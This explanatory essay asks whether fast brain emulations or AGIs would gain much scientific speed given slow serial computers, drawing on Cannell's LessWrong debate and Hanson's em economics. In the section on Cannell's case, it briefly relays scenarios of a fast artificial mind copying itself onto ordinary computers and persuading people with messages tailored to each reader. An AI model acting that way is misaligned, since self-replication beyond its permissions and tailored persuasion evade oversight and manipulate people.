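# Fast emulated minds and parallel computers: would a million-fold subjective speedup help them do science?

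## Emulated brains, subjective speed and parallel hardware

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one, but writers on the future take the idea seriously, partly because an em on fast enough hardware could live through a year in half a minute of ordinary time. Such a mind would not necessarily get through centuries of science in an afternoon, because scientists do much of their work with computers, and ordinary computers would not speed up along with the em. To an em running a million times faster than a human mind, every program would seem to run a million times slower. People who have thought about this disagree on whether it would leave the em with almost nothing useful to compute on, or whether parallel hardware (many processors working at once) would make up much of the loss.

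### What an emulation is

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe scanning the structure of a brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a software model that, on suitable hardware, behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish emulation, which mimics the internal causes of a system's behavior, from simulation, which mimics the outward results. A program that looked up a person's usual answers in a very long list would at best simulate her. An emulation would contain counterparts of her neurons and synapses, and their interaction would produce the answers. Its builders would need an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they would not need to understand how a brain produces thought.

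How small the parts must be is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, a modeller can replace all finer detail with a simplified rule without losing anything that matters to behaviour. They call this scale separation, and concede that emulation is infeasible without it. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their report, most participants placed the level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemical concentrations inside small compartments of each cell. The report estimates that running a human brain at its natural speed would take about 10^18 arithmetic operations a second at the coarse end of that range and 10^25, or ten million times as many, at the fine end.

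Current models fall well short of both emulating a human brain and running one faster than biology. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons thinks any viable emulation must include a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these, even for a worm or a fly. The closest attempt at human scale came in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of biological speed, and the researchers had to extrapolate its wiring from a coarse MRI scan. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years, and he expects the first emulations to be generic human brains rather than copies of particular people.

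### Subjective time

Chemical processes limit the speed of a living brain, because ions have to cross membranes and transmitter molecules have to drift across synapses. A digital model stores the brain's state as a very large set of numbers, and the computer updates that state in small steps, calculating each new value from the old ones. If each step represents a tenth of a millisecond, 10,000 steps make up one second of the brain's life. The emulated mind experiences one second whether the computer takes a day or a microsecond to run those steps.

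Past brain simulations have run at very different speeds relative to real time. Sandberg and Bostrom describe one from 2005 with 10^11 neurons, roughly the human number, that took 50 days to simulate one second of brain activity on a cluster of 27 processors. Another, with 8 million simple neurons on 4,096 processors, ran only ten times slower than real time. Neither was an emulation in the strict sense, but the speed of an emulation can vary in the same way.

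Subjective time is time as the em experiences it, and the speedup factor is subjective time divided by calendar time. The economist Robin Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em* (2016) that ems could change speed by changing hardware. He calls an em running at 1,000 times human speed a kilo-em and one running at a thousandth of human speed a milli-em. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2011) describes how the outside world would look to a fast upload, another word for an em. If the upload ran a thousand times faster than the original brain and watched through a camera, the world would appear slower by a factor of a thousand (quoted in Tomasik 2011, *Sentience and clock speed*).

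The most quoted account of what such a speedup might achieve comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the extract printed as *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulated mind running at 10,000 times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic for the second example is right, since a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours. But the example assumes that the work consists of thinking. A human scholar's millennium would also include many experiments and computer runs, which would not fit into nine hours just because the scholar thought faster.

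The following conversions apply to the two speedups that come up most often.

| | Speedup of 1,000 | Speedup of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar length of a subjective second | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond |
| Calendar length of a subjective year | 8.8 hours | 31.5 seconds |
| Apparent speed of a 3 GHz processor | 3 MHz | 3 kHz |
| Distance light travels in a subjective second | 300 km | 300 m |
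| Subjective length of a one-second wait | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |

A 3 GHz processor's clock ticks three billion times a second. Safari Books Online's *Introduction to Parallel Computing* puts a typical processor of about 1988 at 40 MHz, so a modern chip would tick more slowly for a kilo-em than a 1988 chip does for us, though the modern chip does more per tick. At a million-fold speedup, the modern chip ticks only 3,000 times per subjective second. A program that needs a billion ticks takes a third of a calendar second, which is almost four days for the em. An hour-long run, which many scientists would call short, takes 114 subjective years.

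No signal travels faster than light, which limits how far apart fast ems can be when they interact. Hanson estimates that kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than humans, can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other, because beyond that the signal delay exceeds their reaction time. By the same reasoning, two million-fold ems would have to be within 15 metres.

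### Serial and parallel computation

An outside computer can still be useful to a fast emulated mind because it can do many things at once. Serial steps must run one after another because each needs the result of the last, while parallel steps can run at the same time on many processors. *Programming Parallel Computers*, a set of lecture notes from Aalto University, illustrates the difference with two short programs that multiply numbers. In the first, each multiplication needs the result of an earlier one, so a machine with a hundred spare multiplying units can use only one of them. In the second, the multiplications are independent, so the machine can use every unit.

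Most real computations mix parallel and serial work, and a brain model is an example. Within one time step, the neurons act simultaneously and depend mainly on their immediate connections, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom call brain models naturally suited to parallel machines. The time steps are serial, because computing the brain's state at one step requires its state at the step before.

This distinction corresponds to two measures of speed. Latency is how long one result takes, and throughput is how many results arrive per unit of time. Aalto University illustrates them with its own master's degrees. The latency of a degree is about two years. The throughput is 1,960 degrees a year because thousands of students are enrolled at the same time; if the university taught one student after another, it would be half a degree a year. Doubling the number of places would double the throughput,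 but each degree would still take about two years.

With one processor, a million-fold em gets a millionth as many results per subjective second as a human does, and waits a million times as long, in subjective time, for the first one. A million processors, each running a separate job, would bring the em's rate of results up to the human's but wouldn't shorten that wait. More hardware shortens the wait only when the job itself can be split up, and much of the dispute is about how often that is possible.

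### Processors with few cores and with many

The two main kinds of processor in use today make different trade-offs between latency and throughput. A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's ordinary programs. It has a small number of cores, each a complete processor built to finish a sequence of operations as quickly as possible. A GPU (graphics processing unit) was originally designed to draw three-dimensional scenes and has thousands of simpler units. According to the *Introduction* to NVIDIA's programming guide, a CPU runs a few tens of sequences in parallel, while a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly but with much greater total throughput.

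Aalto University compares the CPU and GPU in its classroom computers, which are modest and fairly old. The CPU runs at 3.4 to 3.8 GHz and has 64 units for single-precision arithmetic. The GPU runs at only 1.0 to 1.1 GHz but has 640 of these units, so in theory it can do about three times as many operations per second (1,400 billion versus 460 billion).

The course sets a problem about finding the cheapest two-hop routes through a network of 6,300 nodes. The baseline CPU program took 397 seconds, the best CPU program took 2 seconds, and the best GPU program took 1.1. To an em running a million times faster than a human, those runs would last about twelve and a half years, 23 days and 13 days. The first attempts on the GPU were no faster than a single CPU core. Nearly all of the gain came from rewriting the program for hardware that was already available, which gives some support to the idea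 that a fast mind could make up for its losses through careful design. But this problem divides unusually well, and the example doesn't show what would happen with one that does not.

The em could not wait for faster clocks either. Clock rates rose fiftyfold between about 1988 and 2002, from 40 MHz to over 2 GHz, but then nearly stopped rising. Manning's *Why parallel computing*, a textbook chapter, dates the change to 2005, when the number of cores on ordinary processors began to climb while clock frequency and power consumption flattened.

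Clock speeds stalled because of energy limits. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* explains why in round numbers. Every two or three years, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip, and the same amount of energy could power 2.8 times as many switching events. Doubling the transistors used up a factor of 2, which left a factor of 1.4 for a faster clock at the same power. Later, the energy improvement fell to a factor of 2 per generation. The extra transistors used all of it, so the clock could not get faster without drawing more power. Transistor counts kept growing exponentially, as Rupp shows in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, and chip designers used the new transistors to add cores.

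Serial programs used to run faster on each new machine without being rewritten. The National Research Council's *The End of Programming as We Know It* (2011) warned programmers that this had ended, and the council knew of no alternative to parallel systems for sustaining the growth of computing performance. Fast ems would face the same problem as human programmers, except that each remaining serial step would seem to them to take a million times longer.

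### Amdahl's law

How much can extra processors do for a single job? The standard first answer is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let p be the share of a program's running time, measured on one processor, that goes to work which can be divided, and let n be the number of processors. The speedup S of the whole program is then at most

S = 1/((1 - p) + p/n).

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one processor and 95 of those seconds are spent on work that can be divided among processors, so that p is 0.95. With a thousand processors, the 95 seconds shrink to less than a tenth of a second, but the other 5 seconds remain, so the program runs 19.6 times faster. A million processors bring the speedup to just under 20, which is the limit for any number of processors. An em running a million times faster than a human would experience a wait of a little over three years for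 the original program, and at least about 58 days for the parallel one on any amount of hardware.

The law gives the maximum speedup for a fixed program. A programmer may raise that maximum by finding another method with a shorter chain of dependent steps (computer scientists call the length of that chain the span). An em with a subjective century to spare has plenty of time to look for such a method. The law also applies outside computing. If p is the share of a research project that consists of thinking, and n is the speedup of the thinker, the same formula gives the maximum speedup of the whole project.

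### The question in dispute

Participants in a discussion on the web forum LessWrong debated whether an em sped up a million-fold would be stranded among machines too slow to be useful, or could do a great deal of science with parallel ones. The answer depends on whether any hardware could run an em that fast, how far additional processors can shorten the computations a scientist needs, and whether ages of subjective time would overcome the difficulty of designing parallel programs. Even if the computing goes well, it also depends on how much of science would speed up along with the thinking.

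## Slow computers or parallel programs: the original argument

The LessWrong discussion began with "Fast Minds and Slow Computers", a post by Jacob Cannell, a programmer who worked on graphics and video games. The LessWrong Wiki's *2011 Articles* lists it under early February 2011. Cannell asked his readers to imagine that they had grown up in a virtual world and then learned that they were artificial minds, running on brain-like hardware a million times faster than a living brain. He called such a mind an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities). It isn't strictly an em, because he did not suppose that it was copied from a particular person, but it thinks as a human does and runs as fast as a million-fold em, and the commenters discussed the two interchangeably. Cannell guessed that the hardware might cost millions of dollars and draw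 a megawatt. The argument about computers assumes this speed and concerns what a mind could do with it.

### Cannell's case

To the fast mind, a gigahertz workstation would seem like a kilohertz one. Cannell pictures the mind in a dark, empty room with a text terminal, because no graphics processor could draw a scene quickly enough for it. Compiling a simple C++ program (translating it into instructions a processor can run) would take a subjective year. Designing a new processor or working out how proteins fold would be hopeless, because both take enormous amounts of computing.

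A year is probably too long for a simple program to compile. A subjective year is about 30 seconds of calendar time, and many small programs compile in a second or two, which would be two or three weeks for the mind. But large programs take minutes or hours, and programmers rarely compile only once, because they have to recompile after fixing each mistake. Cannell considers a mind that tries to copy itself onto ordinary computers. It would spend hundreds of subjective years on the bare minimum of compiling, debugging and installing, and end up with one copy, spread over thousands of GPUs and thinking at normal human speed.

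Better chips would not help much, for a reason that Cannell gives in a follow-up post, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* (2011). A neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second, so a brain takes about a thousand steps to do a second of thought. An electronic brain that also needed about a thousand steps, but took a billion steps each second, would run a million times faster than a human. An ordinary processor made with the same technology would have roughly the same clock speed, so it would tick about a thousand times per subjective second. A faster clock would speed up the mind and the processor together. Cannell also imagines a more efficient electronic brain that needs only 100 steps for a second of thought and runs at 100 GHz. That mind would be a billion times faster than a human, and a processor with the same clock speed would tick only 100 times per subjective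 second. Progress in chip-making could give fast minds more processors, but each processor would still seem slow to them.

Distant computers would be even less convenient. Cannell estimates that a signal would take a subjective day or two to reach a faraway internet site, so the mind would have to keep nearby anything it used often.

He therefore thinks the mind should choose work that needs little computing. Text takes up so little data that even a connection slowed a million-fold could keep a reader supplied. One commenter calculated that a gigabyte a second would become a kilobyte a second to the mind, enough to download an illustrated book in under a subjective hour. The mind could master mathematics, philosophy or linguistics by reading, and then write books. At one book per subjective year, it would finish one every 30 seconds, or about a million in a calendar year. Cannell planned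 to use this writing to persuade people, with messages tailored to each human reader. In science, his advice would make the mind a theorist. It could make a lot of progress in subjects where scholars mainly read and think, but it would depend on other people's data.

### Sixty frames a second

One commenter objected to the dark room, arguing that any technology that could build the fast brain could also build massively parallel CPUs and GPUs. Drawing a three-dimensional scene is what programmers call embarrassingly parallel, meaning that the work splits into pieces that hardly depend on one another. A computer can work out the colour of each pixel separately.

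Cannell replied that even ten trillion billion GPUs would not be enough. Smooth motion takes about 60 frames per subjective second, or 60 million frames per calendar second for a mind running a million times faster. The mind and the GPU have roughly the same clock speed, and the mind gets through a subjective second in 100 to 1,000 ticks, so the GPU has at most a few dozen ticks to draw each frame. Cannell estimated that the fastest graphics pipelines of the time (the stages that turn a description of a scene into pixels) needed about a million ticks per frame. Adding processors would shorten the job only until every pixel had its own arithmetic unit, because the steps that compute a single pixel have to run one after another.

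"A few dozen" is too high. A thousand ticks divided by 60 is about 17, and a hundred divided by 60 is less than two. A GPU often takes hundreds of ticks to fetch a single number from its main memory.

However, Cannell's argument is about delay, though he presents it as one about frame rate. Suppose each frame takes a million ticks, which is a millisecond at 1 GHz. If 60,000 GPUs each started a frame slightly after the previous GPU, together they would finish 60 million frames a second, and the mind could watch a film at its natural speed. But the extra GPUs would not shorten the delay. If the mind turned its head in a virtual room, the view would change a millisecond later, which to the mind is about 17 minutes. So Cannell is right that more GPUs cannot provide an interactive world at that speed, but they could show the mind a recording of a finished simulation, which is often all a scientist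 needs.

The million ticks are also an estimate for the pipelines of 2011, and Cannell did not claim they were a permanent limit. He expected designers to start shortening the chain of steps once GPUs could give every pixel its own thread, perhaps within a decade. Calculating things in advance can also save steps. A commenter on *brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, a later LessWrong post, imagines a boss who demands the sine of a number within two clock ticks. The only solution would be a giant table of answers, which would take a great deal of memory. In the same way, slow machines could prepare views of a virtual room from thousands of positions before the mind entered it. Finding the right view would still take some ticks, and the memory would have to be very close to the processor.

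The mind could instead slow down. Cannell describes one that changes its clock rate to suit its surroundings. At human speed it could have a detailed virtual world and talk to ordinary people. At 1,000 times human speed it would have simple video-game graphics and the company of other minds running at that speed. At a million times it would have only the text terminal and any other very fast minds. Even the thousand-fold setting would need better graphics hardware than he thought existed. At that speed, with a 1 GHz clock, 60 frames per subjective second leave about 17,000 ticks per frame, a sixtieth of his figure of one million.

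One commenter instead suggested skipping the rendering, since people can imagine scenes about as fast as they can see them. The operators of an uploaded mind could put images straight into its visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. To show it a black dog, they would stimulate "black" and "dog" without drawing a dog. Cannell liked the idea and thought it might let a mind enter lucid dreams while fully conscious. That would make the dark room more pleasant but do little for research, because a mental image contains only what somebody already knows or can guess. A chemist who wants to see how a protein folds would still need the positions of its atoms, which are slow to calculate.

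Cannell proposed to build the brain from memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them, which would serve as artificial synapses. Another commenter asked why memristors would be useless for other computing if they could run a visual system a million times faster than biology. Cannell's description of the brain suggests a partial answer. A brain can match a sentence against its whole memory in a few dozen neural steps, because it stores and processes information in the same place and does a vast number of imprecise operations at once. A program built the same way, with a short chain of steps and some tolerance for error, might well keep up with the fast mind, but a conventional simulation would fall behind because it has to carry exact numbers through millions of time steps.

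### The case for parallel programs

The commenter who defended parallel graphics also claimed more generally that a mind with a million times as long to think has time to design good parallel programs, even though they are harder to design than serial ones, and that most scientific problems suit parallel machines. The comment gives no evidence for either claim.

Others said the mind could keep many workstations busy at once. It might not finish any single piece of software much sooner, but it could work on all the pieces of a large project at the same time. One commenter compared it to a team with as many programmers as the project has separable parts, which would spend almost no time on coordination. In human teams, according to a rule of thumb from the software engineer Fred Brooks known as Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers have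 to learn the project and everyone has to keep everyone else informed. A single mind would only lose time switching between tasks.

Another suggestion was that the mind could take over the software it depended on. A human programmer who sends an improvement to a shared software library may wait weeks for its maintainers to respond, which would be unbearable at a million-fold speedup. The fast mind could copy the library to its own data centre, spend subjective years rewriting it, and send the humans a better version a few seconds or minutes later. It would no longer have to wait for other people, but it would still have to wait for machines, because it would need to test the new version on ordinary processors.

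Cannell's general answer to the parallel programmers was that the mind could think about algorithms at full speed but could not load, compile, debug or run a program any faster than a human can. A commenter who did scientific computing thought this mattered less than it seemed, because algorithm researchers spend most of their time thinking of a method and writing it down. The argument was then about how much of their time researchers spend waiting for the computer.

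### How much the waiting costs

The commenter's simulations sometimes ran for days or weeks, but the commenter guessed that computer time made up only 1% of total development time and that an accelerated human would get thousands of times as much done. Cannell doubted the 1%. A single week-long run takes up 1% of two years, and in his own work on games he spent 10 to 30% of the day waiting for computers. He also pointed out that waiting 1% of the time would limit the gain to 100-fold. The commenter then raised the estimate to about 10% and admitted leaving out long runs because they usually coincided with "personal mini-vacations".

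This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole project. If w is the share of time spent waiting and n is the speedup of the thinker, the gain is

g = 1/(w + (1 - w)/n).

Suppose a project takes a human 100 days, 90 spent thinking and writing and 10 spent waiting. A million-fold em does the thinking and writing in about eight seconds but still waits ten days, so it finishes the project only ten times faster. If only one of the 100 days were spent waiting, it would finish 100 times faster.

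The table's last column assumes that the em works on 100 independent projects at a time and has enough machines to run them all simultaneously.

| Share of time spent waiting | Gain at a speedup of 1,000 | Gain at a speedup of 1,000,000 | Gain at 1,000,000 with 100 projects at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 333 |

An em working on one project at a time would waste most of a million-fold speedup. At a thousand times human speed, it would do almost as well and would wait through 27 subjective years in those ten days instead of 27,000. In a later comment collected in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, Cannell himself imagines trillions of solar-powered AIs or uploads running at 1,000 times real time.

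These percentages are two people's guesses about their own jobs, and they may well be too low for an em. Humans can schedule many waits so that they lose no working time. Another LessWrong commenter remembered starting a thesis program in the afternoon and reading the results the next morning. If the program ran for 16 hours, the student lost perhaps an hour or two of working time and spent the rest on dinner and sleep. A million-fold em would wait the full 16 hours, or about 1,800 subjective years. On the other hand, people run programs freely because computing is cheap compared with their own time. An em would have the opposite incentive, and could check its code line by line before compiling it, or work out on paper what a human would leave to a simulation.

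### A hundred projects at once

The commenter proposed getting around the 10-fold limit by batching, which means preparing many independent jobs and running them together, with only one wait. The game the commenter was developing had well over a hundred separate items on its to-do list. A fast mind could write the code for all of them and compile it in one batch. This would multiply the original factor of 10 by another 100, for a total of 1,000.

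The arithmetic is correct if the items really are independent. A hundred of the 100-day projects would take a human 10,000 days. The em would do all the thinking in 13 minutes and then wait ten days for all the machines together, which makes it 1,000 times faster. For a batch of b projects, the gain is

g = b/(w + b(1 - w)/n).

With 10% waiting and a million-fold speedup, the em could do the thinking for about 110,000 projects while it waited for one. It would run out of independent projects, or of machines to run them on, long before the wait ended.

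Computer scientists agree that independent jobs are easy to run in parallel. UVA Research Computing, in *Parallel/GPU Computing*, notes that running many separate copies of a program can scale almost perfectly. Compiling can also be split into independent jobs. In a conference talk called *compile shaders on all the cores all the time*, a developer describes testing a compiler on two and a half million shaders, the small programs that tell a GPU how to draw. Compiling them all for six kinds of Intel hardware takes about 15 million separate jobs, which the developer estimates would take a laptop 18 hours. For a million-fold em, that would be about 2,000 subjective years. With enough processors, the whole batch could finish as soon as the slowest shader compiled. If the laptop kept eight cores fully busy, an average shader would take about 35 milliseconds on one core, and the em would wait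 nearly ten subjective hours for it even with 15 million processors.

Batching raises throughput but doesn't reduce the latency of each result, which is the basis of Cannell's objection. Suppose the mind finishes the code for its first project and starts compiling it. By the time the result arrives 30 seconds later, a subjective year has passed and the mind has just finished writing project 100. It now finds a mistake in the first project's code, which it last looked at a year ago. It relearns the code, corrects the mistake and waits another year to find out whether the correction worked.

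The commenter accepted that this would be an unpleasant way to program, but argued that the mind would have plenty of subjective time to relearn its code after every test and to write "immaculate documentation" to make that easier. The commenter has the stronger argument when progress is measured in calendar time. If each of the hundred projects needed 50 rounds of correction, the mind would spend about 50 subjective years on them, and the people outside would have a hundred working programs in under half an hour.

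The em could also avoid some of the forgetting. Several people in the thread mentioned that a digital mind could slow itself down. If it paused while it waited, the result would seem to arrive at once and the code would still be fresh in its memory. But it could not write code for other projects while paused, so its gain would again be only 10-fold. To get both benefits, it might copy itself for each project and have each copy pause until its result was ready. It would then need storage for a hundred minds, and possibly the hardware to run several of them at once.

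A more serious limit on batching is that one result often determines what to try next. The scientific programmer's proposal to list 1,000 ideas and test them all together works if the ideas are independent and all worth testing. But suppose each experiment has two possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. To get through ten steps in a single wait, the em would have to prepare every experiment that any path might require, which is 1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 512, or 1,023 experiments. It would use about a thousand times as many machines to go ten times faster, and most of the results would be useless. Real research falls between these two cases. A researcher choosing the best setting for a model can test a thousand values at once, but someone tracking down a puzzling error usually needs the result of one test to choose the next.

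Batches also take up memory, as Cannell points out in his later comments about language models. These programs write text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so a computer cannot write a long answer all at once. Operators therefore keep their machines busy by producing many answers side by side. Each answer needs its own working memory, so if one needs a terabyte, a thousand need a thousand terabytes. An em that ran a thousand large simulations together would have the same problem, unless the simulations could share most of their data.

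### Years alone with a terminal

Batching and patient design both assume that the mind can tolerate very long stretches of solitary work. One commenter thought it would go mad. A page that takes a second to turn would seem to take more than eleven days, and a person might seem to need a month to finish a sentence. The mind would live through a decade in less than six minutes of real time, and very few humans have lived alone for that long. The same commenter compared its life to solitary confinement and asked how many programmers would want to spend even a few months rewriting software that way. Another reader replied by asking whether the commenter was a programmer, perhaps implying that programmers would mind the isolation less.

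Cannell thought the comparison was exaggerated. The mind would read text from a terminal, so it would have no physical pages to turn. He compared its situation to being stuck in a basement with an old computer and an internet connection. It could slow down whenever it wanted to talk to people. Anyone who could build one such mind could also build two or three, which could keep each other company at full speed.

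Companions and a variable clock would address most of the objection about loneliness, but they do not show that a human-like mind could stay interested in one problem for centuries. The longest periods of solitude mentioned in the thread are far shorter than that. A mind that could work well for only a few decades at a time would still have far more time to think than any human programmer, but much less than the ages of subjective time some commenters counted on.

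### Where the two sides agree

Near the end of the exchange, the scientific programmer pointed out that computers had been far slower 50 years earlier, while human minds were as fast as they are now, and asked whether it would have been better to be a writer than a programmer then. Cannell replied that it certainly would have been for someone who thought a million times faster than everyone else.

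The comparison with the past does show that slow computers can be useful. For a million-fold em, the classroom GPU at Aalto University could in theory do 1.4 million operations per subjective second, roughly the speed of the fastest computers of the mid-1960s. Scientists did a lot of work with those machines, though each separate chain of steps would run far more slowly for the em than it did for them. But Cannell was asking a different question, which was how the mind could best use its time. Unlike a programmer of the 1960s, who had no special advantage as a writer, a million-fold em could write a million times faster than a human but perhaps program only a thousand times faster. If the two kinds of work are equally valuable, the em should spend its time writing.

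By this stage Cannell had said outright that a greatly accelerated human would still do research and engineering faster than ordinary humans. His larger point was that the gain would vary greatly between fields, with abstract work that needs little computing gaining most. The scientific programmer had granted that a fast mind with slow computers would be less powerful than one whose computers had also sped up. The estimates of waiting time also imply uneven gains, since a project that spends 1% of its time waiting gains ten times as much as one that spends 10%.

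They also agreed on what the mind should build first. Cannell would rather the mind run one or a few projects on massively parallel hardware than switch among a hundred. He suggested starting with a parallel programming language, a compiler and a linker (the program that joins separately compiled pieces into one). Unlike batching, these tools would shorten the wait for each result. The commenter said this would be his or her first project too, even if it took 100,000 subjective years.

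## Robin Hanson's economic view: what speed costs and which software it favours

Robin Hanson asks how much speed people would pay for, whereas Cannell and his readers assumed a million-fold speedup and asked what a mind could do with it. In Hanson's scenario, people rent hardware for emulated minds (ems) much as they now rent computer time, and a faster em costs more. He concludes that most ems would run at roughly a thousand times human speed, with some managers and programmers running much faster. He also expects ems to rely much less than we do on software that must run sequentially.

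### What speed costs

A brain has billions of parts working at once, each slow compared with electronics. An engineer could therefore double an em's speed by using twice as many processors, each simulating half as many neurons. This would also double the em's cost.

Cost stays nearly proportional to speed only up to a limit, which *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, calls the "top cheap" speed. Hanson estimates this limit from the speed of electronic signals and switches at a million times human speed or more, though he allows that it could be lower if energy and cooling are expensive. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson 2012), he had assumed ten million. Above the top cheap speed, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and the premium grows without limit as the em approaches a maximum speed, which Hanson puts at perhaps a billion times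 human speed.

If cost is proportional to speed, a subjective year costs about the same at any speed. A million-fold em is a million times as expensive to run for an hour, but it gets a million times as much thinking done in that hour. Memory complicates this slightly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* compares two ems, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs about twice as much computing power, but her brain takes up no more memory than his. If c is the daily rent for enough computing to run an em at human speed, m is the daily rent for its memory, and s is its speedup, then

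cost per calendar day = m + cs,

cost per subjective day = c + m/s.

The same amount of thinking costs slightly less for a fast em, because it occupies its memory for less time. Halving an em's speed nearly halves its daily cost until memory becomes the main expense. After that, slowing it further saves very little.

### Why most ems would run near a thousand

A LessWrong commenter wondered why anyone with a desk job would run at less than a million times human speed if cost is proportional to speed up to that point.

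For Hanson, the main drawback of speed is that fast ems must be close together to meet comfortably, because signals take time to travel. In the talk, Hanson estimates that ems running 16 times faster than humans can be about 1,000 kilometres apart, and ems running 256 times faster about 60 kilometres. At 16 million times human speed, the limit is one metre. A kilo-em can meet others up to 15 kilometres away, which covers most of a large city. Faster ems have to live closer to their colleagues, and land near the city centre is expensive.

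The commenter still disagreed, arguing that even on cheap land a fast em might have millions of neighbours to talk to, and that it could run fast most of the time and slow down for occasional distant conversations. Hanson replied that each task requires particular people, and that most tasks need to be done at a particular time, with little reward for finishing much sooner.

Hanson also expects ems who talk often to want matching speeds, and so to settle on a few standard ones about a factor of eight apart. He thinks about a fifth of work would be physical, and there the right speed depends on the body or machine. Human reaction times suit human-sized limbs. Smaller limbs swing faster, so a body a millimetre or two tall would suit a kilo-em, while an em steering a supertanker could think quite slowly.

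Running too slowly also has a drawback. Hanson expects the em economy to double in size every few weeks, and he thinks the jobs of ems slower than kilo-ems would change before their careers were over. In three weeks a kilo-em would live through 57 years, which is longer than most careers, while an em at a hundred times human speed would live through less than six years.

*Variations*, another chapter of the book, gives the resulting estimate as about 1,000, with a range of 250 to 4,000. The first ems would run at about human speed, but most would soon move to the faster common speed. That speed might then slowly decline as cities grew and signals took longer to cross them. By contrast, Keith Henson, whom Hanson quotes in *Henson On Ems*, thought ems might run a million times faster than humans because intelligence attracts mates.

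I would not rely much on the factor of four, but the reasons for a moderate speed seem sound for workers who mostly deal with other people or machines.

Hanson's arguments apply less well to a scientist who works alone on a hard problem. He makes exceptions for work that benefits from speed. If two groups were racing to produce the same software, he thinks they would run as fast as possible and the race would be over almost at once. Cannell's million-fold mind could therefore exist in the world Hanson describes as an expensive specialist.

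A specialist who depended on ordinary computers would still gain little by speeding up from a thousandfold to a millionfold. In the earlier example of a project with 90 days of thinking and ten days of waiting, the extra speed would deliver the result about two hours sooner.

### One fast mind or a thousand copies

Anyone who can afford a kilo-em can also afford the computing for a thousand copies of the same em at human speed, although the copies need a thousand times as much memory. Either way, the buyer gets a thousand subjective days of work per calendar day.

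Hanson illustrates the case for speed with a firm of 341 employees. It has 256 workers and one boss for every four people at each level, which makes 64 line bosses and 21 managers above them. He would replace those 21 managers with a single em running 21 times faster. The em would cost about as much as they did, but would not need the meetings they held with one another. Line bosses would speed up during their meetings with it.

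Some LessWrong readers thought this a strange place to stop. One pointed out that 16 workers, four line bosses and one executive, all running at 16 times human speed, would do the same work with about a fifteenth of the memory. Another, in *video robin hanson uploads economics 101*, objected that Hanson's design made no use of the ability to duplicate workers. A third said the larger firm might make sense if its work needed 256 different skills, as translating a book into 256 languages would, but thought this unlikely. Hanson himself sees a related drawback in using one fast mind. An em that does two jobs is probably less suited to each than a specialist, and it loses time switching between them.

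For software, the choice depends partly on Brooks's law. Each copy would start with the original's knowledge of the project, so it would not have to learn it as a newcomer does. But the copies would still have to keep one another informed, because once they begin work they no longer know what the others are thinking. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs.

Hanson describes a developer who tries to limit that problem by designing the main modules of a large system and the interfaces between them, then splitting into one copy per module. Each copy designs smaller modules and splits again. As the modules pass their tests, most of the copies end, and one remains to test each larger module, until a single developer has the whole system. The copies mainly need to discuss the interfaces, so the method works well if the original developer divided the system in the right places.

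Hanson assumes that copies of an em cannot merge once they have diverged. If several copies write a program together, the one that remains at the end has all the code but remembers writing only part of it. A single fast em would have written everything itself, and could notice that a problem in one module resembled one it had solved in another. Hanson therefore thinks it would be especially tempting to give a large, intricate program to one very fast em.

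Independent tasks can instead be divided among copies. Hanson's example is a plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The remaining copy has the rest of the day off and remembers a life of very light work. One kilo-em could not replace the thousand copies, because water and pipes would not move any faster.

Desk work that involves waiting for computers falls in between. A thousand human-speed copies would finish a thousand independent projects like the one above in 100 days. A kilo-em would also take 100 days, 90 to do all the thinking and ten to wait for the final batch. If there is only one project and it can't be divided, the kilo-em finishes in just over ten days, while a human-speed em takes 100 and its copies can't help. The fast mind is never slower in these examples, but the copies' work is easier because their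 computers seem to run at normal speed and each copy has only one project to remember.

### The lone developer

Hanson suggests that very fast individuals or small teams might spend their whole subjective lives building a single software system. A 50-year career would take 18 calendar days at a thousand times human speed, and 26 minutes at a million times.

Such a developer would benefit because the outside world would hardly change during the project. One of Hanson's readers mentioned the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*, whose developers switched engines (the underlying software that runs a game) more than once and had to redo most of their work each time. An em that finished in 26 minutes would not have to worry about new hardware or a competitor's new product.

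Another reader thought small teams could already achieve a great deal, citing WhatsApp, which had only about 50 people when it sold for billions of dollars. Someone replied that 50 was gigantic by historical standards, since a typical programming team in the 1970s had one or two people. If so, working alone would be partly a return to older practice, though programs were also much smaller then.

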